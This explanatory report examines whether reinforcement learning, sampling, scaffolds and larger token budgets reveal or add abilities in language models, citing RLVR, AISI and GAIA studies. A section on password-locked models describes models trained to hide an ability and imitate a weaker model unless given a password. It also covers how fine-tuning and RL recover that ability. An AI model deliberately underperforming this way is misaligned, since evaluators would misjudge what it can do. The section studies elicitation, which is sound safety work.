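Most of the dispute over whether post-training reveals an ability or adds one concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This is the main method behind reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and problems with images before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up, and in most comparisons they moved ahead. On Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained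 version by about 9 points with 128 attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes models find solutions more efficiently but gives them no fundamentally new ways of reasoning.

In one experiment, they tracked Qwen2.5-7B as it trained on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level questions. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

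| Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Long training narrowed the range of problems the model could solve by 5.2 points on the Omni-MATH test, while a short run made hardly any difference. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms, and on MATH500 all six trained models solved more problems than the base model at $k=256$, but at most six more. Their claim that base models "consistently surpass" trained ones is therefore too strong, but such small leads are weak evidence that training added much.

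To check whether the base models had just guessed more, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For the 2024 AIME, they first removed 12 of the 30 problems because the answers were too easy to guess. Of the hardest ones left, the base model had valid reasoning for five of six, setting aside one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. Guessing therefore doesn't explain most of these successes, although the AIME samples are tiny.

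The base and trained models also solved mostly the same problems. The base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems, including all 19 that the trained model solved. In a published range of problems from a programming benchmark, a trained model solved 20, and its base model also solved 19 of them.

Yue and colleagues also compare solutions by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, which is lower when a model gives a text higher probability. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's solutions was about as low as on the more typical of its own. They take this as evidence that the base model could have written those solutions. But the test used only two problems, and average perplexity can be low even when a decisive step is very improbable. If the base model gives one token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of one in a million, that token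 raises the perplexity by only 1.4%, yet the base model would almost never write it.

Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, had a different effect. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every number of attempts tested. This is the study's clearest sign of added ability, and the obvious source is the stronger model's solutions, which contain methods the smaller one may never have found.

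### Problems gained and lost

A model's pass@256 can stay flat while it learns to solve new problems, because it can lose the ability to solve others. *ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025) argued that reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve if training goes on long enough. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) supports a version of this claim. It tracked individual problems and found that some that were unsolvable in 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary training, while a growing number of others became unsolvable. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Training on problems the model already solved more often could lower it.

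The losses matter in practice because these are the problems on which repeated attempts help. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes a training method that preserves a model's ability to solve such problems, which accounted for most of the method's advantage over ordinary training. According to the paper, widening the range of problems a model can solve takes something else, such as distillation, search or tools.

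There is a mechanical reason why ordinary training adds little on the hardest problems. GRPO, the most common algorithm in these studies, samples a group of answers to each problem and gives answer $i$ the weight

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the reward $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If every answer in the group is wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model gets no signal about which attempt to imitate. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this objection to standard training and argues that a curriculum, which orders problems by difficulty, can take a model beyond its base. The barrier is not absolute even without one. A model with a 2% success rate fails eight times in a row 85% of the time, but over many rounds of training it will sometimes succeed.

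Training on easier problems can also enable a model to solve harder ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) multiplies success rates across the steps of a reasoning chain, as with the ten-token answers. If a model gets each of 20 steps right half the time, it completes the chain about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts will almost always all fail. If training on other problems raises the rate per step to 90%, it completes the chain 12% of the time. By the pass@256 test, the model has gained an ability, though it could already do each step half the time.

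"New reasoning" is therefore a poor name for what the two sides disagree about. Yue and colleagues' results are good evidence that the training they studied mostly made existing solutions more frequent. They are much weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can't extend the range of problems a model can solve, because that depends on which problems the model trains on and for how long.

### How much can better sampling recover?

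If training mostly makes good solutions more frequent, a better way of sampling from the base model might do the same. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*, without training or an answer checker. They raised the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescaled, which favours answers that were already likely under the base model.

Lowering the temperature also favours likely text, but it does so one token at a time. Suppose a model starts with A 40% of the time and can then continue in only one way. It starts with B the other 60% of the time, then splits evenly between two continuations. The answer that starts with A is the most likely, at 40% against 30% for each of the others. With the same power of four, low-temperature sampling picks A only 16% of the time, because it chooses the first token by comparing A's 40% with B's 60%. Karan and Du's method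 would pick A 61% of the time.

Computing these probabilities for every possible answer is infeasible, so the program approximates them. It writes a solution in blocks, repeatedly goes back to a random position, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version based on the probability the base model assigns it. This takes about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

With the new sampler, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 rose from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% it reached after reinforcement learning. But plain low-temperature sampling already scored 69.0%, so lowering the temperature was enough to get two-thirds of the apparent gain from training. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the new sampler beat the trained model by 57.3% to 53.7%. That result is less impressive because the model was trained only on mathematics, and the same kind of training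 lowered Phi-3.5-mini's HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on harder problems and with a stricter baseline, in which the base models already sampled at a moderately low temperature of 0.6. Across three pairs of models on MATH500, Karan and Du's sampler recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from training. On 60 AIME problems, it gave no consistent improvement, and the share of Qwen3-4B's responses that ended without an answer rose from 12% to 22%. The successes on MATH500 therefore don't carry over to problems that need longer solutions, at least within the 8,192-token limit.

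The team then tested which of the trained model's choices account for its gain. They ran Qwen3-4B alongside its trained version on 120 AIME problems. Wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, the program used the trained model's token, and otherwise it sampled from the base model. This replaced about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. In the successful solutions that the team examined, about 240 borrowed tokens per response changed the text, although the paper's subtitle refers to "a few decisions".

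| Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's own top token where the two models differ | 14.7% |
| Trained model's token where the two models differ | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The trained model usually opens with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same recovered about a third of the gain from training. The base model clearly already had this part of the ability, since one word can't teach it mathematics. Later in its answers, the trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but rules that forced the base model to write "Wait" at predetermined kinds of places cut its score to 4.5%. Training seems to have improved the model's judgement about what to write at particular points, and no simple instruction tested so far reproduces that improvement.

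With 256 attempts, the base and trained models scored about the same (61.6% and 61.4%), as Yue and colleagues would predict. The combination reached 67.5%, significantly above the trained model but not clearly above the base model. Zhang, Lu and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove training created solutions the base model couldn't reach. It does suggest that the trained model's own pass@256 understates the value of its choices, because training also reduced the variety of its answers.

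### Models with a planted ability

In all these studies, nobody knows the best score the base model could reach. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding an ability on purpose. They trained a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password. The score with the password is the target that elicitation should reach.

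Fine-tuning on a single good worked solution often recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and competition mathematics. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Demonstrations from one subject often restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

Fine-tuning did not always restore the full ability. When the task was to explain the error in a piece of code, fine-tuning on reference explanations left the model well short of its score with the password, regardless of the number of examples. Fine-tuning on samples from the strong model that the locked one had learned to imitate did restore the ability, so the reference explanations were probably hard for the model to copy. Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, also left a gap, although the unlocked model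 did better than Llama 7B.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without demonstrations, rewarding the locked model for correct answers. This often recovered most of the ability, but only if the locked model already gave good answers sometimes. Recovery was poor in mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, a small model that is very bad at mathematics. Reinforcement learning can therefore fail to bring out an ability the model certainly has, so its failure to improve a score is weak evidence that the ability is missing.

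These locks may be easier to open than natural ones. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the strong behaviour into the model shortly before hiding it, which may have made it easier to recover. In a small experiment with models that had the lock from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as much data, though still not much. The researchers also did not try to simulate a developer who deliberately makes a model resistant to fine-tuning.

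The experiments still offer a useful rule of thumb. If a score jumps after one demonstration, the model already had the ability, because one solution to a programming problem can't teach a model to program. We can't conclude that when the jump follows training on 600,000 mathematics problems, as in the equal-training experiments.

### Facts that never reach the output

Pass@k can understate a model's abilities as well as overstate them. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that a model encodes but does not express. They asked three open models about 1,700 questions with one correct answer each, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. They measured how often a given scoring method ranked a correct answer above a wrong one.

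The external methods used only the model's token probabilities, either for writing the answer or for saying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal method was a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. The team trained the probe on other questions, so it couldn't have learned the facts in the test.

The probe ranked answers better in all 12 combinations of model and question type, and its average score was 40% higher than the best external method's. The gap was much larger for Gemma (57%) than for Llama (14%). When asked who produces the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma strongly favoured BMW, which makes an engine called B58. The probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above every wrong one.

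For about 9% of the questions, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked the correct answer first once the team added it. Luck may explain some of these cases, since a random ranking puts one correct answer above four wrong ones a fifth of the time. But the result is more convincing because the team trained the probe with the model's own first choices as the examples of correct answers, so any bias should have been against answers the model never gives.

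Ranking answers correctly shows knowledge only in the limited sense of recognising an answer, which is easier than recalling it. Average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7% when the probe chose among the sampled answers. It would have risen to 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among them, but no user can ensure that. A probe can show that information is present in the weights without showing that anyone could get the model to use it. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) applies internal measurements to reinforcement learning and concludes that training changes the distribution of a model's outputs without changing how the model represents arithmetic errors.

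In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) estimated hidden knowledge from samples alone. They asked models to list theorems and diseases many times, then used the number of rarely named items to estimate how many more would appear in 100 times as much output. Ecologists estimate unseen species the same way. Llama 3 70B named 1,432 of an estimated 1,706 theorems, while Gemini 1.5 Flash named 100 of an estimated 515. Li and colleagues say that models typically express only 20% to 50% of what they know, but in their results only 15 of the 36 ratios of named items to estimated totals are 50% or lower. The method also misses the facts that interested Gekhman and colleagues, which sampling almost never brings out.

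### Which gains were already there

The password-locked models and the "Alright" opening are examples of revealed ability, because a single demonstration or a single word could not have taught the skill. Distillation from a stronger model is the clearest example of added ability. METR's study doesn't settle the question, because its base model was given too little help to tell how much of the 25-point rise better prompting could have achieved.

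Reinforcement learning falls between revealing an ability and adding one. If a base model already solves a problem once in every twenty attempts, training that makes it succeed on most attempts has revealed an ability. This seems to describe most of the gains that Yue and colleagues measured. But when the base model succeeds only once in a million attempts, calling the ability "already there" gives almost no information about what anyone could have got the model to do.

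The size of a jump on a scaling curve therefore depends on the number of attempts allowed. On the Omni-MATH test, 150 steps of reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 15 points with one attempt but lowered it by about one point with 256 attempts.

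## How scores change when models get more tokens and attempts

Qwen2.5-7B answered contest problems in a single reply, so more attempts just meant more replies. An agent can use a larger budget in other ways, such as running code, checking the result and starting again. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the effect of larger budgets in June 2026. It gave recent models far more tokens than most published tests allow and let them keep submitting answers (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*).

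### Five benchmarks and a simple scaffold

The main experiment used three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six attempted five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench: 86 tasks that an agent carries out from a computer's command line.
- SWE-Bench Pro: 100 software engineering problems.
- FrontierMath: 12 expert-level mathematics problems.
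- HealthBench: 100 difficult medical conversations, marked against checklists that doctors wrote.
- Humanity's Last Exam: 100 expert questions from many fields, none of them multiple choice.

The team also reused AISI's earlier results on two cybersecurity benchmarks. One has 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent finds a hidden string by breaking a program or a cipher. The other, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Ten models attempted the first and five the second, which brings the total to 12 different models.

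Each run had a limit of 5 million tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro and 10 million on the other three main benchmarks. The cyber limits were 50 million and 100 million. These limits cover everything the model reads as well as what it writes. An agent rereads its history at every step, so its token count grows much faster than the text it writes.

The scaffold was a plain loop in which the model reasoned, acted and received the result. When the history passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary that the model wrote. After each submission, it prompted the model to refine its answer or try a different approach, up to 999 times. It stopped a run early if a second model classified three or more submissions in a row as equivalent.

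Each of the six models attempted each task ten times. In five of the runs, the model saw only the message "Your answer has been saved" after each submission. In the other five, it learned whether the answer was correct (or its score, on HealthBench), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. On the cyber tasks, however, every run gave correctness feedback.

### The cumulative success curve

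For run $i$, let $s_i$ be the best score among its submissions and $\kappa_i$ the number of tokens used when it first reached that score. The run's curve is

$$S_i(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<\kappa_i\\ s_i & t\ge\kappa_i\end{cases}$$

and the cumulative success curve is the average of these over all runs. A run that first submits a correct answer after 3 million tokens counts as a failure at every smaller budget and a success at every larger one. The curve can never fall, whatever the model does after its best answer.

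To test for a plateau, McFadyen and colleagues estimated how steeply the curve $y$ was still rising at the token limit:

$$g=\frac{y(\text{limit})-y(\text{limit}/2)}{\log_{10}2}.$$

Growth counts as weak if $g$ is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, which means less than 0.3 points over the final doubling. This threshold is very small for samples of this size. On TerminalBench, each model has 430 runs under each type of feedback, so two successes in the final doubling are enough to make a curve count as still rising. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs, one is enough.

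### Gains beyond the usual budget

The team compared scores at its own limits with scores at the limits other testers typically use. Where published limits varied, it started from the highest. The last column shows each gain divided by the number of tenfold increases in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Tested limit (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
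| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising the budgets above their usual levels would improve scores on the two software benchmarks only a little. That looks right for SWE-Bench Pro but doubtful for TerminalBench, where the gain is small mainly because the budget grew by only 37%. By the plateau test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. Its usual token budget is also hard to determine, because its published rules limit time instead of tokens, with limits ranging from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours depending on the task. AISI's July 2026 follow-up, *More compute, more capability*,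 starts from 1 million tokens instead and reports that scores on the two software benchmarks rise by about 25% by 10 million.

The paper reports a FrontierMath gain of 11.7 ± 11.0, which is fewer than one and a half problems out of 12. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is 11.9 ± 10.4, which may be slightly too high because the usual limit on that benchmark counts only the tokens a model writes, while the study also counted those it read.

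The clearest plateau was on HealthBench, where all six models' scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help when a task lets a model use them productively, such as by searching, running tools or checking its work. They add that a different scaffold might still raise the HealthBench scores.

In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published with the security company Irregular in March 2026, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points to the score. According to AISI, larger budgets rarely changed results until about November 2025, because earlier models lost track of their progress or failed to recover from mistakes.

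### Credit for any correct answer

McFadyen and colleagues also measured the gain from a run's first submission to its best one. The average gain was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, at 17.3 points, and smallest on FrontierMath, at 6.4. It was about 14 points on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, and 10.4 on TerminalBench. These gains come from the same runs as the gains from larger budgets, so the two can't be added together. On HealthBench, resubmission helped while tokens beyond the usual limit did not, probably because several short answers fit into 16,000 tokens. (For this comparison, the team also turned HealthBench's continuous scores into passes and failures, with a pass mark of 0.38.)

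A run counts as a success if any of its submissions is correct, even if the model later abandons that answer. Like pass@k, this is generous, because someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell which of twelve submissions to keep.

A score that counts only the first submission leaves out any gain from resubmitting. In the runs without feedback, resubmitting raised scores by 5.3 points on FrontierMath, 8.4 on TerminalBench, 9.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, and 12.7 on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench.

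Counting only the last submission is fairer to a model that corrects itself. McFadyen and colleagues give no figures for this rule, but they report that scoring the first or last submission lowered results on most benchmarks. The loss was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. They found no loss on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept their correct answers. This finding must refer to the last submission, because resubmission added 12.7 points there and scoring the first would lose them. A user could therefore get that gain by taking the model's final answer. On some other benchmarks, a small pilot suggested that a model choosing among the submissions could recover much of the loss.

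The HealthBench scores are also noisy. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, marked the answers, and its scores differed from the consensus of two stronger models with a standard deviation of 0.24. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because they are too high about as often as too low. They do cancel in an average, but not when only the best of several scores counts. If ten errors of this size were independent and normally distributed, the largest would average about 0.37, almost the entire pass mark. Errors on the same conversation are correlated, so the real inflation is smaller, but the HealthBench gains are still the least trustworthy of the five. The same marker was much more reliable on Humanity's Last Exam, where it accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers in a check.

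### What correctness feedback adds

Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Models got about 24% of the questions right on their first submission. Further submissions raised this to about 33% without feedback and about 50% with it. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without, a smaller but still statistically significant difference. Feedback had no significant effect on the other three benchmarks.

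Part of the difference on the exam comes from models that stop trying new answers. Without feedback, 98% of the runs ended because the model kept submitting equivalent answers. A model that treats a wrong answer as correct has no reason to look for another until feedback shows the error.

Feedback also lets a model eliminate candidate answers one by one. This changes the task, much as the "yo be real" prompt did for GPT-3. A score of 50% with feedback is a lower bound on what models can find when they have an answer checker. Few people with an open question have one. McFadyen and colleagues consider the feedback more realistic where checkers already exist, as with runnable code or formal proofs. Capture-the-flag tasks are similar, since an attacker usually knows when a break-in has worked.

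Cumulative success curves also hide any harm from longer runs, because they credit the best answer so far and so can never fall. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two older open models with 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, on 60 AIME problems. Their accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens and then fell.

### Newer models at larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models often gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a small fixed budget often lowers newer models' scores more and changes the differences between models. They split the improvement between generations into three parts: reach (the share of tasks a model solves in at least two runs), reliability (how often it solves those tasks) and efficiency (how many tokens it writes to solve them).

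Reach increased on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which excluded The Last Ones. From the oldest model to the newest, the estimated chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the capture-the-flag tasks and 25 on TerminalBench, but by only 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. On the first three, the increase was significantly larger for harder tasks. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench.

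The paper treats efficiency gains as minor. Efficiency improved on four of the six benchmarks, and the gain on the capture-the-flag tasks was large. The newest model needed to write about a quarter as many tokens as the oldest, or about 40% as many on the 27 tasks that every model could solve. Greater efficiency also helps a model at small budgets, so tests with small budgets still show some of the progress.

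The evidence that newer models gain more from each additional token is strong only for the capture-the-flag tasks. The rank correlation between a model's release date and the steepness of its curve was 0.94 across ten models on those tasks. The correlation was 0.60 on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but a random ordering of six models would give a value at least that high about 7% of the time. It was weak or close to zero on the other three benchmarks.

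The choice of token budget can also change how fast models appear to improve. AISI estimated models' 80% time horizon on cyber tasks, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Across models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. According to the news site The Decoder, the horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens and every 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million.

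Both trends describe the same models, and each depends on the budget, so neither is the true rate of progress. The averages also don't show that some scores fell. AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### One long run or several short ones?

A tester with 50 million tokens can use them on one long run or on 25 runs of 2 million each. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of the short runs. If every task has a 5% chance of success in each run, 25 runs have a 72% chance of solving a given task at least once. If the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, the extra runs solve no additional tasks.

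McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that shared the same total budget, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. At the largest budget, splitting it across ten runs raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench, splitting added only 3 to 6 points and helped only near the top of the budget range. Newer models generally gained less from splitting, and three of them did better on FrontierMath with a single long run.

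An independent study, *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern at larger budgets. It ran four commercial coding agents, including Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.8, for up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems. These problems have no known best solution, and a program scores each attempt, so keeping the best attempt is legitimate.

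The comparison across problems with different scoring scales uses Elo ratings, which come from chess and depend only on who beats whom. The baseline is to make independent attempts and keep the best. Among $n+m$ such attempts, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best of $n$ beats the best of $m$ with probability $n/(n+m)$. The odds are $n$ to $m$, and a tenfold increase in odds adds 400 Elo points. The baseline therefore gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, whatever the problem.

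Several agents at first improved faster than new sessions would have, because they could build on their earlier work. In the pooled results, all four were still improving at the largest budgets, but more slowly than new sessions would have. On one packing puzzle, splitting 100 million tokens among three sessions beat a single session by 264 points and ten sessions by 355. By contrast, the best human contestants in a set of programming contests kept improving for days and overtook the agents.

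A model's score at one budget may be a poor guide to its scores at larger ones. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) analysed two benchmarks of extended tasks and found that models with similar early scores sometimes made very different gains later, and that the later gains came from fewer of the models. On a test of analogue circuit layout, *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026) reports an average score of 0.75 for GPT-6 Astra, which used 11.2 million tokens per task, and 0.48 for the open model GLM-5.3, which used 34.5 million. Using more tokens doesn't by itself make a model better, and models given equal budgets can still use very different numbers of tokens.

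### The same system or a costlier one?

Raising a model's budget from 1 million to 50 million tokens leaves its weights unchanged, but it gives the model more resources as well as revealing what it could already do. One could therefore argue that the two setups are different products, and that the higher score is a poor guide to performance at the smaller budget. A score at 50 million tokens is a lower bound on what the model can do with that many tokens. Someone assessing a well-funded attacker needs that score, while someone choosing a cheap assistant needs the score at a small budget.

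Raising the token limit can add little to the price of a run. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's cyber runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. A more useful measure is the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It starts high because tiny budgets rarely produce a success, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that fail anyway. In AISI's example, the success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. If every run used its full budget, each success would take an average of 40 million tokens at the smaller limit and 167 million at the larger one. The longer runs would be worth the extra tokens only if they solved tasks that repeated short runs could not.

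*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a February 2026 post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates two reasons for the rising cost of running models. Models may be completing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or they may be using more computation relative to the human cost of the same task. Only the second makes a model less economical compared with a person.

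AISI has some evidence for the first reason. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed grew roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. But AISI also says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. That growth is much steeper, since even at a power of 1.0 an hour-long task would need only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task.

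In a note, METR (2026) suggests choosing a measure based on how scores change with spending. If scores level off at a low cost, a score at one reasonable budget is enough. If they keep rising, testers could report how fast they rise, or how much it costs to reach a chosen score. The cost measure is less suited to comparing model generations, because an older model may be unable to reach the chosen score on any budget.

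METR also points out that an agent that knows it has only 1 million tokens may plan differently and submit sooner than one with a larger budget. The cumulative success curves take their low-budget scores from partway through long runs, so they may understate what models can do with small budgets and overstate the gain from large ones. METR says the size of this effect is unclear.

### Reporting the budget

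McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers report scores over a range of budgets, describe the rules for submission and feedback, and compare model generations at matching budgets, from small to large. OpenAI's Noam Brown makes a similar proposal in a 2026 talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, and wants developers' safety frameworks to account for realistic high-budget use.

Of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues examined, 69% gave no token limit and 46% did not say how many submissions a model could make. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that, without matched budgets, a system can appear better simply because its developers spent more on running it. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, does better by limiting the cost of each run and tracing how the success rate changes as that limit rises. However, its agents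 don't know their budgets, and METR would ideally have agents told.

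## Scaffolds: controlled comparisons and public leaderboards

A larger token budget helps an agent only if its scaffold (also called a harness) lets the model do something useful with the extra tokens. AISI used the same simple scaffold for every model in its main experiment. Leaderboards often compare models run in different scaffolds, so the score listed for a model may reflect both the model and its scaffold. In 2026, several research teams ran the same models in different scaffolds to find out how much the combination affects scores.

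### Five models in three scaffolds

GAIA is a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, which must search the web, read files and reason over several steps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 53 questions from the benchmark's easiest level and 86 from the next. Each model had three attempts per question in each scaffold. Starace publicly registered the hypotheses in advance.

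The most basic scaffold, ReAct, lets the model alternate between reasoning and acting. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the same model writes a plan, carries it out and then judges whether its answer is good enough, without seeing the correct answer. In the planner-executor scaffold, the model writes a single plan without using tools, then carries it out in a fresh prompt.

| GAIA Level 2 | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor | Best minus worst, in points (95% interval) |
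|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 22.5% | 20 (12 to 29) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 10 (2 to 20) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% | 65.5% | 14 (7 to 22) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 (10 to 24) |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 (2 to 13) |

The paper's headline gap for Opus is 28 points (21 to 36), twice the gap in the table, because it excludes runs that crashed. A fault in Anthropic's interface ended 43 of Opus's 258 runs with the planner-actor-rater and 53 with the planner-executor, but none with ReAct. The table counts these runs as failures. Excluding them assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the others, which is doubtful because the fault occurred when a model tried to open a web page whose address the software had already cut from its history. This probably happened more in long runs on hard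 questions. The table's gap of 14 points is the safer figure because it is close to the smallest gap that the crashed runs allow.

ReAct came with a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had web search and a text editor, so their lead over ReAct may be partly due to the tools. Those two had identical tools, and which one scored higher depended on the model. Haiku scored 20 points higher with the planner-actor-rater (12 to 29), and Gemini scored 11 points higher with the planner-executor (4 to 19). The other three models showed no clear difference between the two.

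The intervals in the last column make the gaps look more certain than they are, because the best score minus the worst can never be negative. If all three scaffolds suited GPT-5.5 equally well, chance would still produce an average gap of about 4 points. A direct comparison of its best and worst scaffolds gives an interval from –2 to 13 points, which includes zero.

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. The effect differed between models ($p<0.0001$), but not in the predicted way. On the easier questions, the gap was 23 points for Haiku and 4 to 13 for the three most capable models. But on the harder ones, Opus had a larger gap than Sonnet, whether or not the crashed runs counted.

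All five models ran with their reasoning mode switched off to save money. A written plan might partly replace the steps that a reasoning model takes unprompted, so the gaps could be smaller in normal use.

### Scaffolds that lower the score

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LongHarness Bench*, included a condition that the GAIA study lacked, in which the model read everything and answered without any scaffold. They built four tasks, each based on a long collection of text or code:

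- People: find the five people, out of 160, who meet every condition in a query.
- Memos: find the 15 memos, out of 700, that contradict what other memos imply.
- Tracing: follow an eight-step calculation through 320 shuffled records.
- Pairs: find every pair of programs, out of 200, that always give the same output.

An answer counts only if it is completely right, so a model that finds 14 of the 15 memos gets no credit. Each problem had a budget of 3 million tokens. OpenCode and mini-swe-agent are coding agents that work with files and a command line. RLM splits the text and passes the parts to further model calls. This study's version of ReAct searches by meaning.

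| GPT-5.6 Sol | No scaffold | RLM | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58% | 44% | 56% | 42% | 32% |
| Memos | 44% | 92% | 10% | 100% | 6% |
| Tracing | 94% | 76% | 96% | 88% | 82% |
| Pairs | 44% | 2% | 0% | 42% | 52% |
| Average | 60.0% | 53.5% | 40.5% | 68.0% | 43.0% |

Three of the four scaffolds lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's average. The worst single result was on the pairs task, where OpenCode cut the model's score from 44% to 0%. This is a valid but useless lower bound on what the model can do. OpenCode used about 2.8 million tokens per problem on this task, so the model probably reached the limit in many runs before it could answer.

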